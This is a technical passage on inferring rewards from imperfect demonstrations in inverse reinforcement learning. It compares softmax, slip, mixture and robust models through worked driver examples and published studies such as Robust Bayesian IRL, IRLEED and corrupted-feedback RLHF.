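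Psychophysicists know the same problem from fitting curves to people's responses. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, describe an observer who does six blocks of 50 trials, with a different stimulus strength in each block. The slope of the fitted curve measures how quickly performance improves as the stimulus gets stronger, and it is 1.045 with one trial left in the block with the strongest stimulus. The observer then blinks on the last trial, has to guess, and guesses wrong. The slope drops to 0.560, because the fit can only make that error more probable by making the curve shallower everywhere. When Wichmann and Hill allow for a small lapse rate, the slope is 1.062, close to its value before the blink. They concede that the example may look exaggerated because the lapse happens at a stimulus much stronger than the others, but the driver's mistake on the 10 km trip has the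 same feature.

### Allowing for slips

Suppose the observer uses the pure slip model instead, so that the chance of a wrong choice between the two roads is ε/2. For every positive θ, the probability of the record is

(1 − ε/2)⁹⁹ · (ε/2).

The probability of the record is largest when ε/2 is 1%, and it doesn't depend on θ. The observer learns that the driver prefers the main road and takes the wrong one about 1% of the time, but θ = 0.001 fits exactly as well as θ = 1,000. The record is about 400 billion times as probable under this model as under the best softmax fit, which is expected because the example was built around a slip.

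Carbone and Hey (1999), in *Which Error Story is Best?*, explain that standard optimisation methods can't fit more complicated preferences when the error rate is constant. The probability of the data then depends only on how many choices the preferences predict wrongly, so the best-fitting preferences are those with the fewest wrong predictions. As the preferences vary, the number of wrong predictions either jumps or stays the same, which leaves these methods without the smooth gradient they need.

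A mixture of the two models, which has the same form as the lapse model in psychophysics, keeps some information about the size of θ:

P(right choice at stake x) = (1 − ε)σ(xθ) + ε/2.

With ε = 0.02, the probability of a mistake can't fall below ε/2, or 1%, however high the stake. A larger θ always makes the 99 right choices more probable, and beyond a certain point it no longer meaningfully lowers the probability of the mistake on the long trip, so the estimate of θ goes to infinity.

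The observer needs a prior to get a finite answer. Suppose the prior on θ is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. The most probable value of θ is then 6.01 under the mixture and 2.18 under the softmax model. Without the mistaken long trip, the softmax model would have given 6.02, nearly the same as the mixture gives with that trip included.

The two estimates can lead the observer to different predictions about what the driver will do next. Suppose the city introduces a toll on a 1 km stretch of the main road, and the observer knows that paying it lowers the driver's reward by 4 on the same scale. The observer would expect the driver to switch to the back road under the softmax estimate, but to stay on the main road and pay under the mixture estimate.

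In this example, the estimate hardly depends on the chosen slip rate. Raising ε to 10% gives an estimate of 5.97, and lowering it to one in a billion gives 6.02. Only setting it to exactly zero gives the softmax estimate of 2.18. In practice, it is impossible to tell an expert who slips once in a billion choices from one who never slips, yet assuming the first rather than the second nearly triples the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that tiny errors in a model of human behaviour can produce very large errors in the inferred reward, although their proof relies on a contrived case.

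The prior matters much more:

| Standard deviation of the prior | Softmax estimate | Mixture estimate (ε = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 3.34 |
| 5 | 2.18 | 6.01 |
| 50 | 2.19 | 10.1 |

The mixture's estimate of θ, 6.01, therefore depends heavily on the prior. The 99 right choices are strong evidence against small values, since the record is about 120 times less probable with θ = 3 than with a very large θ. But θ = 5 makes it only about half as probable, and above that the trips contain almost no information about θ. The softmax estimate looks much more precise because it barely changes with the prior, but this is entirely due to the one trip on which the driver wasn't paying attention. Without that trip, the softmax estimate would depend on the prior just as heavily as the mixture's does.

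Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this kind of mixture to train AI systems on human judgements in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game, asked which clip was better, and fitted a reward function to the answers. They modified the softmax model by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, reasoning that people's chance of error doesn't fall to zero even when one clip is far better than the other. They also penalised large weights in the neural network that computed the reward, which limits the size of the reward much as a prior would.

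### Proportional and fixed prices

The models give different answers because a mistake lowers the log-likelihood by a different amount in each. Every choice lowers it by minus the logarithm of that choice's probability, and the most probable θ is the one with the smallest total reduction over all 100 choices.

Under softmax with β = 1, the penalty for a mistake with gap g, meaning its negative log-probability, is log(1 + eᵍ). This is very close to g once g is more than about 3, so the penalty is roughly proportional to the value the driver lost. Under the pure slip model, the penalty is log(2/ε) for any positive gap, or about 4.6 when ε = 0.02. In the mixture, the penalty rises as it does under softmax and then levels off at the slip model's penalty. Under the optimality model, the penalty for any mistake is infinite.

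| Gap | Softmax | Pure slips (ε = 0.02) | Mixture (ε = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.31 | 4.61 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 2.13 | 4.61 | 2.06 |
| 5 | 5.01 | 4.61 | 4.10 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 4.61 | 4.60 |
| 20 | 20.00 | 4.61 | 4.61 |

At θ = 6, which is close to the value inferred without the mistake, the gap on the long trip is 60. Under softmax, the mistake then adds 60 to the negative log-likelihood, while the 99 right choices together add only 0.2. Reducing θ to 2.19 lowers the mistake's contribution by 38 and raises that of the right choices by 10, so the overall fit improves. Under the mixture, the same reduction also raises the contribution of the right choices by about 10, but the mistake contributes 4.6 at both values of θ, so the fit gets worse.

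The effect of a mistake on the inferred reward also depends on β. If the observer assumes a fixed scale for the reward and expects the driver to choose well, β will be large and a serious mistake will have even more influence. Zheng and colleagues point out that β weights each observed action, so a single β for the whole record gives mistakes the same weight as the other actions.

The slip model is more lenient than softmax only for large mistakes. At ε = 0.02, a mistake with a gap below about 4.6 is more probable under softmax. A driver who often confuses two nearly equal roads but never makes a serious mistake therefore fits softmax well but looks careless under the slip model.

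The hidden payoffs in economists' version of the model also explain the softmax penalty. These payoffs follow a Gumbel distribution, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes, and very large values are extremely rare under it. With θ = 2.19, the back road's hidden payoff would have to exceed the main road's by almost 22 on the long trip, so a small θ is a much more plausible explanation for the choice.

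A distribution that produces extreme values more often would give a penalty between the proportional and the fixed one. For instance, if the difference between the hidden payoffs follows a Cauchy distribution, the chance of a mistake with a large gap g is about 1/(πg), so the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the gap. Fitted to the 100 trips, this model predicts mistakes on about 1% of short trips and 0.1% of 10 km trips. The estimate is finite without a prior (about 32, on a scale that isn't comparable with the softmax one). An observer can therefore believe that mistakes with large gaps are rarer without believing that they are almost impossible.

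### When the size of a mistake is evidence

If mistakes that lose more reward really are rarer, a slip model leaves out useful information. Another driver might take the back road by mistake on 27 of 100 trips of 1 km and on 5 of 100 trips of 3 km, about as often as a softmax driver with θ = 1 would. An observer using softmax infers θ ≈ 0.99. An observer using pure slips learns only that the driver prefers the main road and errs 16% of the time. The record is also about 17,000 times as probable under softmax as under pure slips. The mixture does nearly as well as softmax. With ε = 0.02 it gives θ ≈ 1.04, and it needs no prior.

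This works only because the stakes vary. If all the trips were 1 km long and 5 in 100 were mistakes, softmax and pure slips would fit equally well and would make different predictions only for trips of other lengths. The observer has to see choices with large gaps to tell the models apart, and even the largest gaps in the data may not be large enough. Pisupati and colleagues note that errors on the easiest stimuli in an experiment may only mean that the stimuli weren't easy enough, so they count an error rate as a lapse rate only if the fitted curve levels off there.

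Some experiments on people show no sign of a fixed error rate. In *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024), people saw some of a set of red and green cards and forecast which colour was in the majority. Their forecasts were mixed when the numbers were close, but they never forecast red when green led by six or more cards, and always forecast red when red led by seven or more. A softmax-type model fitted this pattern with about the same level of noise across the payment and feedback conditions. For people like these, an apparent mistake in an obvious case would be strong evidence that the observer was wrong about what they wanted.

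This conflicts with what Christiano and colleagues assumed about the people judging their clips, but the tasks were very different. Their contractors averaged three to five seconds per comparison and made several hundred to several thousand comparisons, so they could easily have been inattentive at times.

Carbone and Hey compared the two kinds of error using choices by 80 people, who each answered 100 questions about which of two gambles they preferred, then answered the same questions again several days later. The researchers fitted nine theories of preference to each person's answers, once with a constant chance of error and once with random noise added to the difference in value. The added noise makes errors rarer as the difference grows, much as softmax does. After a penalty for extra parameters, the constant error rate generally fitted better. Its advantage may be larger than the results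 suggest, because the search method for the constant-error fits wasn't guaranteed to find the best one.

This is only an average, however, and people differed greatly. For two of the first four people, all nine versions with a constant error rate fitted better than any version with value-dependent noise. For another of the four, eight of the nine best-fitting versions had value-dependent noise. Carbone and Hey conclude that looking for one error model for everybody would be seriously misleading. They also found that the better error model can depend on the theory of preference it is paired with, so an observer can't always work out how a person errs before working out what the person wants.

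## Estimating the reliability of each action together with the reward

An observer can spot the odd trip out among 100 by eye, but needs an algorithm for 100,000. Knowing the reward would show which actions were probably mistakes, but inferring the reward requires knowing which actions to trust. Expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical method for problems with hidden variables, starts from a rough guess at the reward, uses it to estimate how reliable each action is, then uses those estimates to improve the guess, and repeats.

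### EM for a mixture of softmax and slips

Suppose the expert slips with probability ε and otherwise chooses by softmax. In the expectation step (E-step), the observer takes the current reward R as given and uses Bayes' rule to work out the probability that each recorded action a_k, taken in state s_k, was a slip:

w_k = (ε / |A|) / ( (1 − ε) · P_softmax(a_k | s_k, R) + ε / |A| ).

In the maximisation step (M-step), the observer refits the reward, giving each action less weight the more likely it is to be a slip. The new reward maximises

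Σ_k (1 − w_k) · log P_softmax(a_k | s_k, R) + log P(R),

where P(R) is the prior. The new slip rate is the average of the w_k. The observer repeats the two steps until the numbers settle.

In the example with 99 right choices on 1 km trips and one mistake on a 10 km trip, the estimates nearly reach their final values after one round. The calculation starts from the softmax estimate, θ = 2.18, with a slip rate of 2% and a normal prior with a standard deviation of 5. Under the softmax model, the choice on the long trip has a probability of about 3 in 10 billion, whereas slips produce it 1% of the time. The E-step therefore puts the probability that it was a slip at 99.999997%. For each right choice, this probability is 1.1%, because a slip leads to the right road half the time. In the M-step, the long trip has practically no weight, and the estimate of θ jumps to 6.01, where it stays in later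 rounds. The slip rate settles at 2%, or two slips in 100 trips, because there is on average one slip that happened to lead to the right road in addition to the visible mistake.

The M-step is much slower in a full MDP, because the observer has to recompute the Q-values for every candidate reward.

EM never makes the fit worse from one round to the next, but it can get stuck at a poor solution. As a contrived example, suppose the phone rings before 15 trips of 10 km, and the driver takes the back road every time. The softmax estimate is then θ ≈ −0.07, a very slight preference for the back road. This preference is so weak that neither road is surprising, so the E-step gives every choice about a 2% chance of being a slip, and the M-step returns almost the same reward. EM started from θ = 6 treats all 15 long trips as slips and settles at θ ≈ 5.9 with a slip rate of 26%. This second solution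 makes the record hundreds of trillions of times as probable, but EM can't reach it from the first. The usual precaution is to run EM from several starting points and keep the best result.

Guo, Zeng and Wang (2024) used a similar mixture to study people in *HMM for Discovering Decision-Making Dynamics Using Reinforcement Learning Experiments*. They modelled participants who either chose by softmax or picked at random, and who could stay in either state for several trials. Their E-step therefore also uses the neighbouring trials, so an odd choice is more likely to count as a lapse if it comes among other odd choices. They found that patients with major depression were less engaged in the task than healthy participants. The experimenters set the rewards in this task, so the method, unlike IRL, didn't have to infer them.

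### Degrees of reliability

In this mixture, an action is either a slip or an ordinary softmax choice. Robust Bayesian IRL, the model of Zheng and colleagues, also allows for anything in between. Each recorded action has its own reliability α, a hidden number between 0 and 1 that replaces β in the softmax formula. The action is an ordinary softmax choice at α = 1 and completely random at α = 0. If two roads have a gap of 10, the driver takes the worse one about once in 22,000 trips at α = 1 and 27% of the time at α = 0.1. The mixture is the special case in which α is 0 with probability ε and 1 otherwise.

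Since a single action says little about its own reliability, a lot depends on the prior. Zheng and colleagues wanted one that strongly favours values near 1 but doesn't penalise values near 0 too much. They wrote that it is difficult to find a well-known distribution like this between 0 and 1 (although a beta distribution with both parameters below 1 also piles up at both ends). Instead they defined α = exp(−γ²), where γ can be any real number and has nothing to do with the discount factor. A γ of 0 gives α = 1, and a large γ in either direction gives an α close to 0. They then gave γ a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at 0 and long tails:

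p(γ) = (b/2) · exp(−b|γ|).

To find what this implies for α, note that |γ| = √(−ln α). The chance that α is below some value x is the chance that |γ| is above √(−ln x), which is exp(−b√(−ln x)). Differentiating this gives the density of α:

p(α) = b · exp(−b√(−ln α)) / (2α√(−ln α)).

The prior density goes to infinity as α approaches 1, because the square root in the denominator goes to zero. It also goes to infinity as α approaches 0, because the factor 1/α grows faster than the exponential shrinks.

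If γ instead has a normal prior with variance v, the density of α near 0 is proportional to α^(1/(2v) − 1) / √(−ln α), which goes to zero when v is below 1/2. Zheng and colleagues compared their model with a version whose normal prior has the same height at γ = 0, which makes v about 0.42 in the setting they used. The table shows how each prior distributes reliability.

| Reliability α | Laplace prior on γ | Normal prior on γ |
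|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 7.2% | 0.1% |
| Below 0.1 | 15.6% | 2.0% |
| Between 0.1 and 0.9 | 51.6% | 59.8% |
| Above 0.9 | 32.8% | 38.2% |

These figures use b ≈ 1.22. Zheng and colleagues' formula for the prior gives b = 1.5, but their algorithm relies on an identity that gives the square root of this. With b = 1.5, the Laplace prior gives 39% of actions a reliability above 0.9 and 10% a reliability below 0.1. With either value, the prior is much less sparse than its purpose suggests, because it gives about half of all actions only moderate reliability.

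Averaging over α gives the penalty for a mistake when there are two actions to choose from:

| Gap | Softmax | Softmax and slips (ε = 0.02) | Laplace prior | Normal prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 60 | 60 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 10.0 |

With the normal prior, the penalty grows roughly with the logarithm of the gap. With the Laplace prior, it grows roughly with the square root of that logarithm, so it is almost constant, and a very large mistake has little more influence on the reward than a moderately large one. The Laplace model also predicts fairly frequent mistakes, with the driver taking the worse road 4% of the time even when the gap is 60.

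### Computing the reliabilities

Zheng and colleagues also use EM, with γ as the hidden variable for each action. Their E-step has no exact solution, and the sharp peak of the Laplace prior makes it awkward to approximate. They therefore write the Laplace distribution as a mixture of infinitely many normal distributions with mean 0, whose variances follow an exponential distribution. Each action then has a second hidden variable, the precision λ, which is 1 divided by the variance.

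They approximate the joint distribution of γ and λ by treating the two as independent, a technique known as variational inference, and update each in turn:

1. Given the current average of λ, the distribution of γ is proportional to the softmax probability of the action at α = exp(−γ²), times a normal density with mean 0 and variance 1/E[λ].
2. Given the current average of γ², the average of λ becomes b/√E[γ²].

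If the action is a bad mistake under the current reward, it is more probable when γ is far from 0, so E[γ²] rises. This lowers the average of λ and widens the normal density, so γ can move even further from 0. These updates usually converge in fewer than 10 rounds, with a low estimated reliability for the action.

The first update has no formula for E[γ²] either, so they estimate it by importance sampling. For a mistake, the distribution of γ is symmetric, with one peak on each side of 0, so they can keep just the positive half. They fit a normal curve to that peak, draw samples from the curve, and weight each sample to correct for the difference between the curve and the true distribution. About 80 samples per action were enough.

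The E-step estimates the average of α and α² for every action. The M-step would ideally maximise the expected log-probability of the actions, but this contains the average of a logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which can't be calculated exactly. The method replaces it with a known bound that needs only the two averages. It then runs Ramachandran and Amir's Policy Walk algorithm, which takes a random walk through possible rewards and spends more time at the more probable ones. The average reward along the walk becomes the new estimate. EM's usual guarantee that the fit never gets worse doesn't apply, because the new estimate is an average instead of a maximum and the E-step is approximate.

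### Tests on grid worlds and taxi records

Zheng and colleagues first simulated experts crossing grids of various sizes, where each square had a random cost. They made 10% of the trajectories anomalous by drawing α from a Beta(10, 90) distribution, which has a mean of 0.1. For the rest, they used Beta(90, 10), which has a mean of 0.9. They compared their method with the version that has a normal prior and with Ramachandran and Amir's original method, which treats all actions as equally reliable.

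They used four measures: the squared error of the inferred reward, how well the inferred reward ranked the actions in each state, the ratio between the average reliabilities of good and anomalous trajectories, and how well the estimated reliability separated the two groups. Their method did best on all four, followed by the version with the normal prior.

However, the model estimated one α for each trajectory, so this test measured how well it detects bad trajectories, not isolated slips in good ones. Bad trajectories are much easier to detect. A single wrong action with a gap of 2 is about 4 times as probable at α = 0 as at α = 1, which is weak evidence that the action was unreliable. Five such actions sharing one α are together about 1,300 times as probable at α = 0 as at α = 1. The simulated experts also chose actions by the softmax formula that the method assumes, and the anomalous experts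 were careless but still pursued the right reward.

The second test used more than 3,000 taxi trajectories from an area of Shenzhen with about 500 road segments. Zheng and colleagues built a training set in which 10% of trips were anomalous, meaning that the taxi had no passenger or people had labelled the trip a detour. They held back 15% of the trajectories, all with passengers, to test how well each method predicted the drivers' choices. The negative log-likelihoods for their method clustered around 0.04, which corresponds to an average probability of about 96% per choice, and the other methods did significantly worse. Their method was also the best at identifying taxis without passengers in training sets from four days.

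Zheng and colleagues conclude that sparse noise is quite common in real driving data. The experiment can't support this, because they chose the share of anomalous trips themselves. Also, drivers without passengers have a different goal, finding passengers, so they aren't making mistakes. The taxi test therefore shows that the method can separate drivers with different goals, which is useful, but like the grid test it provides little evidence of how the method handles one missed turn on an otherwise good trip.

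The results also depend on settings that Zheng and colleagues chose "after careful tuning". One is the scale of the prior. When they increased it on the taxi data, the method became worse at detecting anomalous trips, because the prior then allows fewer unreliable actions. Another halves the weight of the prior relative to the data. An observer without labelled anomalies would find both harder to choose.

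### Why most of the data has to be good

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, point out that Zheng and colleagues' method can identify anomalous demonstrations only if most of the demonstrations come from experts. Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2020), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*, state that their own method also needs experts to provide more than half of the data, which they call a typical assumption for learning from noisy data.

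Suppose 60 honest drivers each pass 10 junctions with two roads and always take the short one, while 40 dishonest drivers always take the long one. A model with one reward and random slips can explain one group well but has to treat the other group's choices as noise, each with probability 1/2. It fits best when it treats the smaller group as noise, so it correctly infers that short roads are better. If 60 drivers are dishonest and 40 are honest, it infers that long roads are better, and the honest drivers appear unreliable.

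The requirement is weaker when the mistakes are random, because they don't consistently favor the same wrong action. A driver who chooses at random between two roads on 80% of trips, and correctly on the rest, still takes the better road on 60% of all trips, so with enough data we could tell which road is better.

Tangkaratt and colleagues warn of another way to get the wrong split. Their method trains a classifier to separate expert from non-expert actions, using labels that the method itself assigns. If it labels some expert actions wrongly, training on those labels can make the classifier more confident in the error. EM can have a similar problem, although its weights are probabilities rather than firm labels.

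Brown and colleagues avoid the majority requirement by using extra information, someone's ranking of the trajectories from worst to best. Their method searches for a reward that explains the ranking, so it can infer a useful reward even if all the demonstrations are poor.

### Estimating each demonstrator's expertise

If the observer knows who provided each trajectory, it makes sense to use that information. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, describe a method called IRLEED that gives each demonstrator i two kinds of error. The demonstrator misjudges the reward by an amount δ_i, and chooses with precision β_i:

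P_i(a | s) ∝ exp(β_i · Q(s, a; θ + δ_i)).

The shared reward weights are θ, and the Q-values include the entropy bonuses of the maximum causal entropy model. A new taxi driver who misjudges the rewards has a large δ_i, and a careless one has a low β_i. The method compares the features of each demonstrator's trajectories, such as distance or time on main roads, with those that the model predicts. It adjusts θ to reduce the differences over all demonstrators, giving more weight to those with higher β_i. It adjusts δ_i to reduce the differences for demonstrator i alone. The precision β_i rises if the demonstrator collects more of their perceived reward than the model predicts, and falls if they collect less.

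The data can't fully separate the shared reward from the individual errors, because only the sum θ + δ_i affects behaviour. Suppose one driver acts as if a toll costs 3 and another as if it costs 5. The true cost could be 4, with errors of −1 and +1, or it could be 0 or 10, with larger errors. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true reward is a best fit but not the only one, and they don't guarantee recovering it. In the neural-network version of IRLEED, they penalise the squared size of the errors, which favours 4 in this example. This penalty is sensible if the drivers' errors cancel out. But if every driver overestimates the toll by 2, the method includes the overestimate in the shared reward.

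In a small grid world, IRLEED learned policies that did 30.3% better on average than those from maximum entropy IRL, across 121 combinations of demonstrator accuracy and precision with five simulated demonstrators in each. The gain was largest when the demonstrators were precise but had the wrong reward in mind. In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, IRLEED reached 1.28 times the best demonstrator's return when the demonstrators were imprecise and inaccurate. IQ, the method it builds on, reached 0.68 times that return. The two methods did about equally well with clean data.

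In two Atari games, Beliaev and Pedarsani combined a trained program's play with recordings of skilled people, whose screens had different colours and timing. IRLEED scored 17% more than IQ on average. But neither method came close to its demonstrators in Space Invaders, where IRLEED averaged 910 points, the program's recordings 1,285 and the people's 1,801. The researchers examined the inferred reward itself only in the grid world, where IRLEED removed a false preference for one corner that standard IRL had picked up from the demonstrations.

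IRLEED estimates a reliability β_i for each driver and doesn't look for individual slips. With a single driver, only the product of β_i and the perceived reward affects the fit, so the record of 100 trips would give the same 2.19 as an ordinary softmax fit. The method is better suited to a company with a few bad drivers than to one where all drivers occasionally miss a turn.

### Outside information about expertise

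Two methods from 2026 also deal with demonstrators of mixed quality, and both use information from outside the demonstrations. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) assume that each demonstrator mixes steps from one optimal and one suboptimal policy, in unknown proportions. They train a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each step. If one demonstrator is better than another, steps typical of the better one are more likely to be optimal, so once the proportions are known, the classifier's predictions can be used to score how good each step is. Their algorithm alternates between estimating the scores and estimating the proportions, much as EM does. They use the learned score as a reward for training a policy, but don't claim that it represents what the demonstrators want.

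The algorithm sometimes fails by giving all demonstrators nearly the same proportion of good steps. Pan and colleagues detect this from the low variance of the estimates and restart with new random values. The algorithm can also label the two groups the wrong way round, because the data don't show which policy is the good one. To fix this, they ask an expert to check five steps and swap the labels if most are wrong, though checking only one step worked about as well.

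With this help, the method doesn't need most of the steps to be optimal. In one test, six demonstrators took only 5% to 15% of their steps from the optimal policy. On a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, the learned policy scored 5,932, while the best competing method without access to the true labels scored 1,473. A standard method trained only on the optimal steps scored 5,542. However, Pan and colleagues used the true average proportion of optimal steps to set how many steps to treat as optimal, and an observer wouldn't normally know that proportion.

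In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), the observer specifies the most reward each demonstrator could be losing instead of estimating their expertise. The method keeps only the rewards under which no demonstrator loses more than their limit. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but not enlarge it, and the true reward stays in it if the limits are correct.

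Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that served as shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew about one portal and otherwise acted as if there were none, so their mistakes were systematic. The error of an inferred reward was how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy when both were scored by that reward. With their method, the error fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. With a maximum entropy method, it only fell from 0.564 to 0.550. More demonstrators didn't help the maximum entropy method much because it fitted their combined behaviour, and each portal had one demonstrator who used it and up to 19 who ignored it.

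Kim and colleagues fixed every β_i at 1 and didn't estimate individual reward errors, so this isn't a direct test of IRLEED. Their own method also needs limits that an observer may not know. They suggest starting with loose limits and gradually tightening them while checking how well the inferred reward performs and how badly the demonstrators violate the limits.

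## Explaining behaviour with the fewest or the cheapest mistakes

Estimating the reliability of each action requires a formula for how likely each mistake is, and the inferred reward depends on that formula. An observer who doesn't trust any such formula can look for a reward under which the expert made as few mistakes as possible, or one under which the expert's mistakes lost as little reward as possible. The two searches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same expert.

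### Counting mistakes

Economists met this problem when they tried to infer people's preferences from what they buy. If a shopper buys tea when they could have afforded coffee, the purchase is evidence that they prefer tea. But real purchases often form cycles, such as tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea. In 1985, Houtman and Maks proposed finding the largest set of purchases that a single consistent preference can explain. The rest count as exceptions.

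The same approach works for a driver who can choose from three roads into town, except that roadworks close one road on each trip. The driver takes the high street over the ring road on the first trip, the ring road over the back road on the second, and the back road over the high street on the third. No ranking of the roads fits all three trips, but treating any one trip as a mistake leaves a ranking that fits the other two, so the smallest number of mistakes is one.

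In IRL, the observer looks for the reward under which the fewest recorded actions are suboptimal. This is equivalent to allowing k deviations and minimising k. When slips are rare, the resulting reward is also the most probable one under the pure slip model.

Choosing the reward that leaves the fewest mistakes fails without a further condition, because a constant reward leaves none. To exclude constant rewards, the observer can require a margin, so that an action counts as explained only if its Q-value exceeds that of every alternative by at least 1. Every action is then a mistake under a constant reward. The observer should also limit the size of the reward, since otherwise a tiny preference could be scaled up to meet any margin. A drawback of the margin is that if a driver is indifferent between two roads and alternates between them, half of the trips will count as mistakes.

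Once the observer has decided which actions to excuse, the rest is easy. If the remaining actions show what the expert does in every state, the conditions on the reward are linear inequalities like Ng and Russell's. Together with the limit on size, they define a polytope, which is a region with flat sides. Different choices of excused actions give different polytopes, and the rewards that allow at most k mistakes are the union of all of them. (If excusing actions leaves a state with no trusted action, the observer has to try each action there as the best one, which adds more polytopes.)

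The three trips into town show why a union is awkward to work with. With a margin of 1, each of these rewards leaves one mistake:

| Excused trip | High street | Ring road | Back road |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Third | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The average of the first two rewards is (0.5, 1, 1.5), which leaves two mistakes. The average of all three is the constant reward (1, 1, 1), which leaves three mistakes. An observer therefore can't summarise the acceptable rewards by their average, and a search that improves the reward in small steps can get stuck in the wrong polytope. The number of polytopes also grows quickly. With 100 actions, there are 100 ways to excuse one and about 75 million ways to excuse five.

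The difficulty of the search depends on how the reward is built. If every action in every state can have its own reward, the observer can make any set of choices optimal, and minimises mistakes by treating the expert's most frequent action in each state as the right one. If the reward is instead a weighted sum of a few features, such as time and fuel, each choice between two roads gives one inequality on the weights, and the observer tries to satisfy as many inequalities as possible.

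Johnson and Preparata proved in 1978 that a geometric version of this problem, finding the half of a sphere that contains the most points, is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case in a reasonable time. They also gave an algorithm whose running time grows roughly as nᵈ⁻¹ for n choices and d features. This is manageable for two features, but with the 24 features in the helicopter example, even 100 choices would take on the order of 10⁴⁶ steps.

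### Penalising the size of each mistake

Maximum-margin methods avoid the search over excused actions by letting the expert miss the margin by any amount and charging for the shortfall. For a choice between two options, the condition becomes

θ · (features of the chosen option − features of the rejected one) ≥ 1 − ξ_i, with ξ_i ≥ 0.

Here θ holds the reward weights and ξ_i is the slack variable for choice i. The observer minimises the sum of the slacks plus a small penalty on the size of θ. A mistake with gap g has slack 1 + g, so its penalty rises linearly with the value lost. Counting the positive slacks would instead give each one the same penalty. Summing their sizes gives a convex problem, which has no false minima where a search could get stuck.

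Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich used slack variables this way in their 2006 method, maximum margin planning. Each demonstrated route has its own slack variable, and the required margin is larger for alternatives that differ more from the demonstrated route.

On the familiar record of 99 correct trips of 1 km and one mistake on a 10 km trip, the slack method does well. It infers θ = 1, the smallest value that gives every short trip its full margin, and it would have inferred the same without the mistake. However, this depends on all the correct trips having the same length. Suppose the driver instead makes 33 correct trips each of 0.5, 1 and 2 km, and then one mistake on a longer trip. With a negligible penalty on size, the estimates are:

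| Length of the trip with the mistake | Inferred θ | Fewest mistakes possible |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake | 2 | 0 |
| 10 km | 2 | 1 |
| 20 km | 1 | 1 |
| 60 km | 0.5 | 1 |
| 120 km | −0.008 | 1 |

Raising θ above 2 doesn't reduce the slack on the correct trips, and it increases the slack on the mistaken one. Each unit by which θ is lowered from 2 adds 0.5 to the slack on each of the 33 shortest trips, or 16.5 in total, and reduces the slack on the mistaken trip by that trip's length in km. If the mistaken trip is longer than 16.5 km, total slack therefore keeps falling as θ drops to 1, below which the 1 km trips also add slack. As under softmax, one large enough mistake outweighs all 99 correct choices.

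### Correcting individual labels

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, penalise a correction to each answer instead. Like Christiano and colleagues, they infer rewards from people's labels marking the better of two clips or texts. Their model adds a hidden number δ_i to the softmax formula for each label:

P(label i) = σ(Δ_i + δ_i),

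where Δ_i is the reward of the preferred item minus the reward of the other one, and σ is the logistic function. If the reward disagrees strongly with a label, Δ_i is very negative, and a large δ_i can make the label probable anyway. The method assumes that most of the true corrections are zero. It fits the reward and the corrections together by minimising, over all labels, the sum of

−log σ(Δ_i + δ_i) + λ|δ_i|.

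The last term is an L1 penalty, proportional to the absolute size of the correction. Statisticians often use it as a convex substitute for counting nonzero entries, because it sets many entries to exactly zero. Here λ is the weight on a single label's correction.

The best correction for a given reward has a simple formula. Increasing δ_i by a small amount lowers the first term at a rate of σ(−Δ_i − δ_i) and raises the second at a rate of λ. The two rates are equal when Δ_i + δ_i = log(1/λ − 1), so the best correction is

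δ_i = max{ log(1/λ − 1) − Δ_i, 0 }.

Bukharin and colleagues alternate between this formula and a small update of the reward, which adds almost nothing to the cost of training.

Putting the formula back into the penalty eliminates δ_i and shows what the method does to the reward. Call the rate at which a label pushes its own Δ_i upwards its pull. Under plain softmax the pull is σ(−Δ_i), which approaches 1 for a label that the reward strongly contradicts. After the correction it is

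min{ σ(−Δ_i), λ }.

So the method is ordinary softmax fitting with each label's influence on the fit capped at λ. The correction doesn't reject any label completely, because even a label that strongly contradicts the reward still has influence λ.

In a mixture with slips, the pull disappears. Christiano and colleagues' assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time was an early example of such a mixture for comparisons. They fixed the rate for all labels and didn't estimate which ones were random, but their formula already makes a label less influential when the reward contradicts it badly:

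| How far the reward contradicts the label | Pull under softmax | With corrections (λ = 0.1) | With 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.0008 |

The same calculation applies to the driver if each trip is treated as a comparison between two roads. A trip's pull on θ is then its pull on Δ_i multiplied by its length. With λ = 0.1, a mistake on a long trip influences θ about as much as a mistake on a trip a tenth as long does under softmax:

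| Length of the trip with the mistake | Softmax estimate of θ | With corrections (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 2.19 | 4.58 |
| 20 km | 1.37 | 3.88 |
| 50 km | 0.06 | 2.93 |
| 100 km | just below 0 | −0.02 |

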